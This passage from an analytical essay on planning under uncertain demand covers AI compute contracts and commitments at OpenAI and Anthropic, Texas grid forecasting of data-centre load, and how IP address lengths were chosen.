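Stan warns that part of the 43% increase may come from a change in definition, because the July figure includes infrastructure. The $665 billion forecast, which The Decoder takes from a report by The Information, supports this caution because it dates from about the same time as the $600 billion target but is 11% higher. Anthropic's figure is lower than any of OpenAI's, but it covers only signed contracts, and the company will probably sign more before 2030.

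According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, OpenAI expects total revenue of about $840 billion from 2026 to 2030, slightly less than it plans to spend on compute and infrastructure. It expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in. If revenue were 20% below plan and spending didn't change, that shortfall would grow to about $446 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and was already on course to use it up by 2028.

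OpenAI's experience in 2025 helps explain why it wants more compute. Its revenue of $13.1 billion was within 1% of its forecast, but demand for its services exceeded expectations and it had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice. The cost of running its models quadrupled, and its margin fell to 33%, well below the 46% it had aimed for. The company needed to forecast how much compute each dollar of revenue would take, as well as the revenue itself.

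Under the newsvendor rule, OpenAI should buy more compute than its median need only if its margins recover. The company expects future margins of 52% to 67%, which would justify buying 103 to 127 units for a median need of 100. Its 2025 margin would justify buying 79. OpenAI's plan therefore depends on both higher revenue and cheaper inference.

### How contracts change the decision

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A shorter lead time would let it base purchases on a better forecast. In the invented example where a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus, reducing the forecast's log standard deviation from 0.55 to 0.39 lowers the best purchase from 159 units to 139. It also lowers the expected cost of errors by 37%. Companies should therefore be willing to pay more for capacity they can order closer to when they need it.

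Most suppliers want a long, firm commitment. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic has promised at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft on these terms (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It pays only as the companies deliver the capacity, so it isn't charged for a late data centre until it opens. But Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

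By November 10, 2026, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). They run to 2045, and $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

In the November 2 version of the filing, about $214 billion of the $895 billion total was less firm because it was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. The total excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic estimated in possible payments with no fixed commitment, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

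A termination clause can greatly reduce what an AI company has to pay if demand falls. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI unit, which owns the data centre Anthropic rented in May, over terms that extend into 2029. That is about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But from March, Anthropic can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so if demand fell after that, it could leave after paying about $9 billion more.

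Even under a firm contract, a surplus in a growing market lasts only until demand catches up. The company loses a year or two of payments on the unused compute, and may go bankrupt if it doesn't have enough cash to cover them. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, and partner fees and marketing took the same share of it as before, the company would be short by about $48 billion a year. Its $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and credit lines would cover that shortfall for about three years, not counting salaries and other compute. This fits Amodei's claim that things would have to go "pretty badly" before the company was in financial trouble.

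Companies can reduce the cost of a surplus by renting it out. SpaceX rented Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre, with a capacity of about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. But SpaceX found a customer because compute was scarce. If AI demand is lower than expected everywhere, many companies will have spare chips at once and the rental price will fall. A planner who uses today's price to estimate the cost of a surplus will underestimate it.

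An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA said that Google's TPUs are riskier to lease out again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. In one $63 billion deal, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has taken on part of this risk. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom pays the difference between the sale price and that 72.5%. With $10 billion outstanding and a sale price of $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. The guarantee protects the lenders, but it probably also helped Anthropic get the lease.

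A company can also buy in stages. It signs a firm contract for the capacity it will almost certainly need, and pays a fee for the option to take more later. Suppose a unit of compute costs $1 and supports $3 of revenue, as in Amodei's example, and demand is equally likely to be 50 or 200 units. An option costs 20 cents, plus the usual $1 if the company uses it. (The demand and the fee are invented.)

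| Contract | Profit if demand is 50 | Profit if demand is 200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units firm | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 200 units firm | −$50 | $400 | $175 |
| 50 units firm, options on 150 | $70 | $370 | $220 |

In this example, the options are better than a firm order for 200 units as long as the fee is below 50 cents, which is the price of a unit multiplied by the chance of not needing it. But they only transfer the risk to the supplier, who has to build the capacity before knowing whether the customer will take it. A supplier with other customers waiting has little reason to accept that risk for a small fee.

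### Choosing without probabilities

All of these calculations need a probability for each level of demand, and the record of AI compute is too short to provide reliable ones. Minimax regret, a rule proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, does not require probabilities. The planner lists several scenarios and calculates the regret of each possible purchase in each scenario, which is the gap between its profit and the best profit possible in that scenario. The planner then chooses the purchase whose largest regret is smallest.

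The next table uses the same prices, without options, and invented demand of 50, 100 or 200 units.

| Units bought | Profit at demand 50 | Profit at demand 100 | Profit at demand 200 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $300 |
| 100 | $50 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| 150 | $0 | $150 | $300 | $100 |
| 200 | −$50 | $100 | $400 | $150 |

The rule selects 150 units. A more cautious planner, who wanted the best possible result in the worst scenario, would buy only 50.

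One objection to this rule is that a single extreme scenario can determine the answer, however unlikely that scenario is. Adding a scenario with demand of 1,000 units raises the recommended purchase from 150 units to 683. If demand then turned out to be 50 units, the company would lose $533.

The objection is largely correct. In this example, minimax regret gives the same answer as the newsvendor rule would for a planner who thought every level of demand between the lowest and highest scenarios was equally likely. Choosing the scenarios therefore has much the same effect as stating a probability.

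Its defenders can reply that the planner should exclude scenarios that break a physical limit. Amodei used this argument against ordering $10 trillion of compute from mid-2027, which he said the world couldn't produce. But a limit on world chip production is far too high to constrain a single company's scenarios much. The planner should therefore recalculate the answer without the highest scenario, and rely on the original answer only if it barely changes.

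Robust decision-making, a method developed at the US research institute RAND, handles extreme scenarios better. The planner sets a minimum acceptable result, tests several plans against many combinations of assumptions, and looks for the conditions in which each plan fails. Real studies may test thousands of combinations, but this example uses four. Suppose the company wants to avoid a loss when demand is weak (50 units) and to earn at least $200 when it is strong (200 units). Results that miss these targets are in bold.

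| Plan | Weak demand | Weak demand, prices halve | Strong demand | Strong demand, supplier can't honour options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units firm | $100 | $25 | **$100** | **$100** |
| 100 units firm | $50 | **−$25** | $200 | $200 |
| 150 units firm | $0 | **−$75** | $300 | $300 |
| 50 units firm, options on 100 | $80 | $5 | $280 | **$80** |

The plan with options fails only if the supplier can't deliver, and the plan to buy 100 units fails only if demand is weak and there is also a price war. The company can compare those two risks or look for a contract that reduces one of them. Adding a scenario with demand of 1,000 units wouldn't change which plans pass, because the company judges each plan against a fixed target rather than the highest profit it could have made.

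The planner still has to choose the targets and judge which failures are likely enough to matter, so the method still depends on rough probabilities. But it is easier to judge whether a supplier will deliver than to estimate the whole distribution of demand for 2028. Amodei's reasoning is closer to this method than to the newsvendor rule. He looked for a purchase that the company could survive if growth came a year late and that would still meet most of the demand in a strong year, and he accepted that it would fall short in the very best one.

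## Planning electricity for data centres that may not be built

AI companies buy compute a year or two ahead, but a new power line can take about ten years. Grid planners therefore have to rely on what data-centre developers say they will need. Developers often ask for more power than they will use, and some ask for power at sites they will never build.

Planners need spare power plants in case some break down, and an allowance for demand that differs from the forecast. They have long records of how often plants break down, but only a few years of evidence on how much of the promised data-centre demand arrives.

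### Spare plants and the one-day-in-ten-years standard

The reserve margin is the amount by which available supply exceeds peak demand, usually given as a percentage of the peak. Planners often set it to meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard, under which supply should fall short of demand on no more than one day in ten years on average. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which assesses the continent's grids, uses both measures to decide which regions are at risk (NERC 2026, slides).

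As an invented example, suppose demand peaks at 10 GW on 20 days a year and is much lower on other days. Each power plant supplies 0.5 GW, so 20 plants are just enough if they all work, but each has a 5% chance of being out of order on any given day. Ten years have 200 peak days, so the standard allows a 0.5% chance of a shortage on each one.

| Plants | Capacity (GW) | Reserve margin | Chance of a shortage on a peak day | Days short in ten years |
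|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0% | 64% | 128 |
| 22 | 11 | 10% | 9.5% | 19 |
| 23 | 11.5 | 15% | 2.6% | 5.2 |
| 24 | 12 | 20% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 25% | 0.12% | 0.24 |

This grid needs 25 plants, because 24 narrowly miss the standard. The calculation assumes that plants fail independently, but a cold spell that interrupts gas supplies can stop many at once. A planner who ignores this will build too few.

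A fairly small error in the demand forecast can undo most of this protection. If peak demand is 11 GW instead of 10 GW, the same 25 plants leave a reserve margin of 14%, and the grid runs short on 6.8 days in ten years, 28 times as many as at 10 GW. Meeting the standard at 11 GW would take 27 plants. If the planner builds 27 and demand stays at 10 GW, customers pay for two plants they don't need, so choosing how many to build is another version of the newsvendor problem.

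*PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, would have shortages on more than 13 days a year, about 130 times the 0.1 days the standard allows.

### How a request becomes a forecast

A developer in Texas starts by asking the local utility for a connection. Some developers make requests in several places for a single project because they don't know which site will get power first. The utility passes the request to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid. ERCOT separates signed contracts that include a financial commitment from "officer letters", in which a utility executive vouches for a project that has no signed agreement.

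ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) discounts these requests by comparing earlier ones with what happened:

| Adjustment | Evidence | 100 MW data centre in an officer letter |
|---|---|---|
| Start 180 days later | Average delay of projects due in 2022 to 2024 | 100 MW, but half a year later |
| Multiply by 49.8% | Average peak use of data centres due in 2022 to 2024, as a share of the power requested | 49.8 MW |
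| Multiply by 55.4% | Share of officer-letter projects due in 2024 that had connected | 27.6 MW |

These discounts could be too large. The IEA notes that operators fill data centres with servers gradually and often ask for an oversized connection at first. A site that opened in 2024 may therefore have been using much less power than it eventually will. If use rose to 80% of the request, the 100 MW project would count as 44 MW, 60% more than ERCOT's figure. Some of the projects that ERCOT counted as not connected may have been running late, in which case the forecast counts the same delay twice.

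The discounts could be too small for newer requests, which may include more speculative projects. The number of officer letters rose from 92 in the 2024 forecast to 281 a year later, according to slides from ERCOT (2025). Over the same year, the utilities' figure for data-centre demand in 2030 grew from 30 GW to 78 GW.

S&P Global reports that a 2023 state law required ERCOT to use the utilities' undiscounted figures, so ERCOT had to ask regulators for an exception. Regulators allowed a compromise for transmission planning in 2025. The compromise discounts officer letters but counts contracted projects in full and leaves out the 180-day delay. On that basis, ERCOT (2025) expected a peak of 150 to 156 GW in 2031, compared with the utilities' 218 GW.

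So far, these figures can be checked only one year ahead. In 2025 the utilities' forecasts for 2026 totalled 109 GW. By early August 2026 the state's record peak was 91 GW, so the undiscounted total looks about 20% too high. The Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026) gives forecasts for 2026 of 112 GW before discounts and 90 to 98 GW after them. The actual peak was near the bottom of the discounted range. But hot weather can move a summer peak by several gigawatts, and most of the 2026 demand came from customers who were already connected. Accuracy one year ahead is therefore weak evidence of accuracy for 2031, when new data centres will make up far more of the total.

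The next undiscounted figures were much higher. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gives a peak of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, about four times the record. When ERCOT announced the forecast, it called it "not a prediction of what will be built".

ERCOT offered regulators two ways to lower the forecast. They could apply the share of earlier computing projects that had connected on time, or they could count only projects that passed a new set of tests. In June the regulators chose the tests. Commissioners said this would base the forecast on actual numbers, according to an ERCOT monthly summary (2026).

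### The Texas queue and the August pause

The tests are part of "Batch Zero", ERCOT's first attempt to study large requests together instead of one at a time. It covers customers that want at least 75 MW. Mature projects that already have a full study become "base load" and get all the power they asked for. ERCOT studies less advanced projects to see how much power the grid can supply each one between 2028 and 2032, and leaves the rest for a later batch.

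Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, gave state legislators a preliminary breakdown of the requests as of July 28 (Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*):

| Status | Projects | Requested power (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, but ERCOT has yet to decide how to treat them | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible for a study of how much power they can have | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded for failing to submit a technical model | 47 | 20 |
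| Excluded for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT to verify and audit data-centre projects before letting them proceed. The energy journalist Sonal Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that the queue was then about 474 GW, around 90% of it for data centres. The table gives 498 GW, but the two counts may not cover exactly the same projects.

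ERCOT stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more permission to switch on. This immediately affected 17 projects that had completed every other step and were due to connect by the end of 2026, with a combined peak demand of 6.6 GW over five years (ERCOT, August 2026 presentation). The research firm BNEF warned that the governor's audit of data centres could delay 49.8 GW of load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The pause didn't cover approved sites already under construction, sites that generate their own power or parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid (Houston Public Media, 2026, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*).

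Verification requires evidence that a speculative developer would struggle to produce. Every project needs a deed, lease or similar claim to its land. Depending on its stage, a project may also need orders for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, signed construction contracts and a customer for the finished building. Developers must also disclose any similar requests they have made elsewhere, which should help ERCOT find duplicates. ERCOT disqualifies projects that fail verification or whose developers don't reply.

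By September, 362 projects requesting 191.8 GW had provisionally qualified, while 373 requesting more than 300 GW had not, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). A few months earlier, ERCOT had expected "roughly 100+ GW" to qualify. Its tests removed most of the requested capacity, but the remaining requests still totalled twice the state's record demand.

Even a project that passes every test may use much less power than it has reserved, because the tests mainly assess whether a developer will build. The 49.8% discount concerned how much power a finished data centre draws. If that ratio still holds, the 65 GW of base load would peak at only about 32 GW. This estimate is rough, since some of those customers aren't data centres and newer sites may run closer to full capacity. But a planner who treats the full 65 GW as future demand has included a large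 margin, perhaps unintentionally.

The pause also delayed the long-term forecast it was meant to improve, because ERCOT decided to wait for verified projects before publishing its figures. That in turn delayed its assessment of whether Texas will have enough power plants. In November the state's environmental regulator resumed reviewing data-centre permits, saying that ERCOT had finished its audit (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). But in early December ERCOT still planned to complete the audit by December 10 and present it a week later (KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*, 2026).

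By then 95% of the projects had answered ERCOT's survey, but only six of more than 400 were willing to publish their answers, so outside forecasters will find it hard to check for duplicates themselves. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office in January. Planners can't use past completion rates to estimate how much demand a moratorium would remove.

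### Comparing requests with the supply of chips

A planner can test the totals against the number of chips that factories could make. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW of AI data centres worldwide in 2031, less than the Texas queue alone. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that large customers across the US have requested more than 1,000 GW. That exceeds even the upper bound of 780–870 GW that Europe 2031 derives from lithography capacity. Even if the sites drew only half of what they requested, they would need about 500 GW, a third more than the forecast for the whole world.

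The comparison is not exact, because some of the requests are for factories or ordinary data centres, and some are for after 2031. But those exceptions are far too small to explain the gap, and most of the requested capacity won't be running AI chips by 2031.

A local planner can't do much with this result, because it doesn't identify which projects will fail. Suppose a developer asks two utilities for 1 GW each and intends to build at only one of the sites. If each utility plans for 0.5 GW, the total is right. That may be good enough for power plants, which can serve customers across a wide area. But a power line serves a particular place, so one utility will have a line that is too small and the other a line it doesn't need.

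NERC's latest long-term assessment, published in January 2026, projects that summer peak demand across North America will grow by 224 GW over ten years (POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*). New data centres account for most of the increase. Chip factories could probably also make enough chips for these data centres, since Europe 2031 forecasts that the world will add about 340 GW of AI data centres by 2031 and most of today's capacity seems to be in the US.

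Passing the test doesn't make the forecast reliable. A year earlier NERC had projected growth of 132 GW, so it raised its figure by about 70% from one edition to the next. It compiled the new figures in mid-2025, before much of the recent growth in the Texas queue. They were still current in October 2026, when a federal official cited them at a meeting of energy and nuclear regulators (The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026)).

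According to Henry in *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, NERC found a risk of inadequate supply in 13 of 23 areas. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT and PJM are among the areas at high risk. Critics have questioned the supply figures as well as the demand figures. The consulting firm Grid Strategies says NERC appears to assume fewer new power plants than other forecasters do, which would make shortages look more likely.

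Short-term forecasts show much slower growth. The US Energy Information Administration expects national electricity use to rise by 90 TWh in 2026 and 64 TWh in 2027, according to CNA's *US power demand to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*. The 2027 increase equals an average draw of about 7 GW. In 2025, Texas utilities alone projected that their peak demand would rise by 29 GW between 2026 and 2027. If that added load averaged 60% of its peak, it would draw about 17 GW, more than twice the increase now expected nationally.

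### How many data centres are late

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported, using figures from the research firm Sightline Climate, that only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW of US data-centre capacity due to open that year was under construction. Other outlets soon turned this into a claim that half of the year's data centres would be late or cancelled.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think this is badly wrong. They found from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They also say that most of the supposedly delayed projects were early announcements that nobody should have expected in 2026. One developer announced a 5 GW campus in Texas, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no sign of work. They had left such projects out of their own forecast for the end of 2026, which changed over six months by about 1% for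 the largest cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5% for rented ones.

SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it benefits from casting doubt on free alternatives. The small revisions show that its forecast was stable, but not that it was right. Knuhtsen and colleagues also claim to have correctly predicted that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but they were writing in June and had only matched the company's own guidance. The satellite evidence is more convincing. If two companies had more than 5 GW under construction, Sightline's count can't have covered the whole country.

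Their own examples show that serious projects can also be late. The cloud company Nebius promised 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW running in mid-December. In June 2026, Oracle told investors it would hand over a large New Mexico site in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the site to have no power until 2029, because the gas pipeline it depends on needs a full federal review.

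The dispute is mostly about 2026, and planners can already see which of that year's data centres exist. For later years, both sides agree that many announced projects won't open on time. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis describe 311 GW of the Texas queue as "phantom" demand. The queue was just over 410 GW in April, which leaves about 100 GW of credible projects. ERCOT's tests provisionally let through almost twice as much. Either SemiAnalysis is too strict or ERCOT's tests still let through many projects that developers won't complete, and the verification results should help show which.

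### Power plants built on site

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas plants. The IEA finds that a reliable onsite supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, partly because the load varies a lot. A data centre with no grid connection also has to provide all its own spare plants, while customers on a grid share theirs.

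The next table uses the same 5% chance of a breakdown for a hypothetical 1 GW data centre that can tolerate about four hours of shortage a year.

| Size of each generator | Needed if all work | Needed for reliable supply | Extra capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 5 | 8 | 60% |
| 100 MW | 10 | 14 | 40% |
| 50 MW | 20 | 26 | 30% |

Breakdowns alone therefore give a range close to the IEA's. Smaller generators need less spare capacity because losing one matters less.

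The extra capacity adds to demand for gas turbines when manufacturers are already struggling to keep up with orders, which rose 70% in 2025. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the US. If that figure counts all the generators, it would cover only about 9 to 21 GW of demand. About a fifth of the onsite gas projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA also says most data centre operators would rather connect to the grid, so planners can't assume that an operator with its own plant will never ask for a connection.

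### Who pays if the demand doesn't arrive

Utilities usually recover the cost of approved lines and power plants through customers' bills. If a data centre uses less power than expected, other customers may have to pay for the unused equipment. Developers can request more power than they need at little cost to themselves unless the rules make them pay for the excess.

A deposit is the simplest remedy, though it screens out weak applicants better than duplicate applications. To enter Batch Zero, most large customers had to put up $50,000 per megawatt requested, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 1 GW data centre that is $50 million, or 0.1% of Dylan Patel's $50 billion estimate for such a site. A developer with no financing would find that hard to raise. A large company could apply at five sites for $250 million and still consider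 it a small price for getting power sooner.

Minimum-payment tariffs also affect how much power a serious developer requests. They work like a take-or-pay contract for a fixed share of the capacity that a customer reserves. Suppose a utility builds equipment costing $100 million a year for a data centre that reserves 1 GW and then uses 500 MW. (These figures and the 80% minimum are invented.)

| Arrangement | Data centre pays per year | Other customers pay per year |
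|---|---|---|
| Payment for power used | $50 million | $50 million |
| Minimum payment of 80% | $80 million | $20 million |

With an 80% minimum, a developer that expects to use 500 MW can reserve up to 625 MW without paying for unused power. Reserving 625 MW instead of 1 GW also improves the planner's forecast, because the site will use 80% of its request instead of half. But the tariff protects other customers only while the data centre's owner can pay. If an AI company goes bankrupt because demand for its services is weak, the utility loses the payments just when it has the most unused capacity.

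A utility can go further and ask the customer to pay for the equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues mention an agreement under which Meta pays the utility Entergy the full cost of building and operating a dedicated power plant.

Flexible connections reduce the amount of new equipment needed. The Texas rules let large customers connect if they allow ERCOT to cut their power when local lines are overloaded, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). Flexible connections can also reduce the need for spare power plants. In the earlier example of a 10 GW grid with 25 plants, a new 1 GW data centre with an ordinary connection would require two more plants. If it agreed to give up power during shortages, the grid could connect it without any new plants. The data centre would lose some power on about seven days in ten years, and on most of those days it would have to give up only half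 its power. With batteries or backup generators, it might be able to keep running.

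## Sizing an address space for an unknown number of machines

Unlike grid operators, who can revise a demand forecast every year, network protocol designers have to fix the address length at the start, because every machine has to read addresses in the same format. In *Technical Criteria for Choosing IP The Next Generation (IPng)*, Partridge and Kastenholz (1994) thought that Internet users would accept an incompatible change to the basic protocol at most once every 10 to 15 years. They urged designers to imagine the Internet in 20 years and build for that.

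Designers can at least afford a large margin, since ten extra bits multiply the number of addresses by about a thousand.

### Thirty-two bits for an experiment

IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol used during the Internet's early growth, has 32-bit addresses, so there are 4.3 billion of them. Vint Cerf chose that length in 1977, when he ran the project at ARPA, the US defence research agency. In *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?*, Cerf (2019) recalls that some people wanted 32 bits, some wanted 128 bits and others wanted addresses of variable length. He thought 128 bits was "way over the top", and programmers disliked variable lengths because a computer would take extra time to find each field in a message.

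He reached 32 bits with the same kind of multiplication that forecasters use for devices per person. According to a passage quoted in *IPv4 address length technical design*, he and Bob Kahn allowed for 128 countries with two national networks each, or 256 networks, which takes 8 bits. They allowed another 24 bits for the computers on each network, enough for about 16 million. Computerworld reports that computers were then million-dollar machines in air-conditioned rooms and that Australia had 12 million people, fewer than the number of computers allowed on a single network. The total number of addresses was close to the world's population.

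Vint Cerf had spent a year listening to engineers argue and wanted to find out whether the technology worked at all. In *Vint Cerf on the Origins of 32-bit IP Addressing*, he says he considered 4.3 billion addresses "enough for an experiment". That was reasonable for an experiment, but people kept using the protocol after it succeeded.

The estimate of two networks per country failed first. In *The Recommendation for the IP Next Generation Protocol*, Bradner and Mankin (1995) expected the Internet to reach 100,000 networks by 1996, about 390 times the original 256. Engineers had already redivided the 32 bits to allow up to 16.7 million networks. In 1994, the Internet had only about 3 million computers, less than 0.1% of the number of available addresses (4.3 billion), but engineers were already designing a replacement for the 32-bit address.

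### Forecasting when the addresses would run out

The first warning was about a shortage of mid-sized address blocks. Under the rules of the time, an organisation received a block of about 16.7 million addresses (Class A), 65,536 (Class B) or 256 (Class C). In August 1990, three engineers projected that the Class B blocks would run out by March 1994. Giving organisations several Class C blocks instead would have eased the shortage, but each block added an entry to the tables that routers use to direct traffic, and those tables were already growing about 1.5 times as fast as memory technology. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's standards, therefore adopted a scheme that lets routers treat many neighbouring blocks as one.

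In 1994 an IETF working group projected that the IPv4 address space would run out between 2005 and 2011. Critics called this too optimistic because a popular new product, such as an Internet-connected television box, could use up the addresses sooner. They also called it too pessimistic because the group had counted as used the large blocks given to network providers, which might take years to pass those addresses on to customers.

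The forecast was fairly accurate. In June 2011, PBS (2011) reported that Asia had run out of addresses, at the very end of the projected range. Registries had helped postpone the shortage. *The Host-Density Ratio for Address Assignment Efficiency* (Durand and Huitema, 2001) reports that by 2001 they were already handing out addresses under increasingly strict rules.

A date is also easier to forecast than a quantity when growth is fast. If the number of addresses in use doubles every year, a forecaster who is wrong about current use by a factor of four misses the date by only two years. At that rate, a six-year range in the date corresponds to a 64-fold range in the number of addresses needed at any one time. A forecast can therefore help a planner decide when to start work on a replacement even if it is almost useless for choosing the replacement's size.

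### Where the requirement of 10^12 came from

Partridge and Kastenholz required the new protocol to handle at least 10^12 machines and 10^9 networks, and preferably more. They credited the first figure to a white paper that had taken the expected number of homes in the world and added two orders of magnitude "for 'safety'". Mario Vecchi of Time Warner Cable wrote that paper, *IPng Requirements* (1994), to present the cable television industry's view.

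Vecchi took 10^12, which he called the "current common wisdom", as given and checked whether it left enough room for homes. The United States had about 10^8 households, and he assumed the world had 100 times as many, or 10^10. Since this was 1% of 10^12, he concluded that there should be enough addresses left for businesses, schools, governments and other users. Partridge and Kastenholz treated the remaining 99% as a safety factor of 100.

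The number was older than the white paper. In November 1992, Partridge and Kastenholz (1992) asked for support for 10^11 machines in *Criteria for Choosing IP Version 7 (IPv7)*, without explaining why. In December, they raised this to 10^12 after a discussion at an IETF meeting in Washington. Vecchi wrote his first draft more than a year later, in February 1994, so the "common wisdom" he tested was probably their own requirement. They then cited his test as the reason for it. A planner who found the same figure in both documents could easily have mistaken it for two independent estimates.

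Vecchi's household count was also far too high, since the world had fewer than 6 billion people in 1994. Assuming five people per household, there were a little over a billion households, so 10^12 was nearly 1,000 times that number. The margin was about nine times what Partridge and Kastenholz believed it was.

Partridge and Kastenholz then made a larger change, because they expected each home to have its own network. Vecchi had mostly counted each home as one machine, although he warned that a household would probably need several addresses. The two concluded that the Internet might need 10^12 networks and up to 10^15 machines.

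| Step | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US households | | 10^8 |
| Households worldwide, by Vecchi's estimate | 100 | 10^10 |
| Room for other users, or "safety" | 100 | 10^12 |
| Each home as a network of machines | 1,000 | 10^15 |

Counting the machines inside homes instead of the homes themselves raised the total ten times as much as the safety factor did. The implied 1,000 machines per network had no justification either. Partridge and Kastenholz kept the formal requirement at 10^12 machines and 10^9 networks. By Vecchi's count, 10^9 networks wouldn't have been enough for the homes alone.

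### How much of an address space people can use

Fifty bits are enough to number 10^15 machines, but networks run out of addresses long before they have used them all, because addresses are hierarchical. A telephone number identifies a region, then an exchange, then a subscriber. Each region needs spare numbers for growth, and one region can run out while its neighbour has plenty. Durand and Huitema point out that these losses multiply. A plan with three levels that uses half the values at each level uses only 12.5% of its addresses.

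Huitema (1994), in *The H Ratio for Address Assignment Efficiency*, proposed a measure that allows for this:

*H = log10(number of machines) / number of bits*

If every address were in use, *H* would be about 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2. Christian Huitema calculated *H* for several numbering systems, focusing on those whose operators had to add digits or stop growing.

| System | Machines or subscribers | Bits | *H* |
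|---|---|---|---|
| French telephones, when numbers went from 8 to 9 digits | 10 million | 27 | 0.26 |
| DECnet, a physics and space science network | 15,000 | 16 | 0.26 |
| US telephones, when area codes ran short | 100 million | 33 | 0.24 |
| Internet, 1994 | 3 million | 32 | 0.20 |
| Hardware addresses for local networks (not yet full) | 200 million | 46 | 0.18 |
| SITA, with seven-letter addresses | 64,000 | 35 | 0.14 |

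The address length needed for a given number of machines, in bits, is the base-10 logarithm of that number divided by *H*. For 10^15 machines, that is about 58 bits at the optimistic *H* of 0.26 and just over 107 at the pessimistic 0.14. A 64-bit address would therefore be enough only in the optimistic case, while 128 bits would be enough in both. Huitema considered 128 bits "entirely safe" for the next 30 years.

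The pessimistic end depends on SITA alone, which Huitema called an extreme case because its addresses used fixed-length codes at each level. At SITA's efficiency, 32 bits could serve only about 30,000 machines, and the Internet already had 100 times as many. The calculation is therefore better evidence that 128 bits would be enough than that 64 bits would fail.

Seven years later, Durand and Huitema replaced *H* with the host-density (HD) ratio, which runs from 0% to 100%:

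*HD = log(addresses in use) / log(addresses available)*

Durand and Huitema found that the French telephone system, the US telephone system and DECnet had all reached about 87% when they ran out of addresses. (The US figure is higher than an *H* of 0.24 would suggest because it is based on the shorter numbers used before the change.) The two telephone systems dropped to about 80% after adding digits. Durand and Huitema concluded that operators are comfortable up to 80%, struggle at 85% and can rarely go beyond 87%.

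| Address length | Comfortable (HD of 80%) | Practical maximum (HD of 87%) | At SITA's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 51 million | 240 million | 30,000 |
| 64 bits | 2.6 × 10^15 | 5.8 × 10^16 | 900 million |
| 128 bits | 6.7 × 10^30 | 3.3 × 10^33 | 8 × 10^17 |

On the newer measure, 64-bit addresses could comfortably serve 10^15 machines, because Durand and Huitema left SITA out. Whether 64 bits looks adequate therefore depends on whether that one historical case is included.

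Even the practical maximum of 240 million machines may be too low for 32 bits. Huston argues in *Considerations on the IPv6 Host Density Metric* (2006) that telephone systems are a poor guide, because they divide numbers by geography and several companies need blocks in each area. Internet providers receive one block for their whole network and usually divide it into three or four levels, using 60% to 80% of the addresses at each. If the whole Internet had four levels with 75% in use at each, 32 bits would serve about 1.4 billion machines, nearly six times the practical maximum.

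### Whether 128 bits was wasteful

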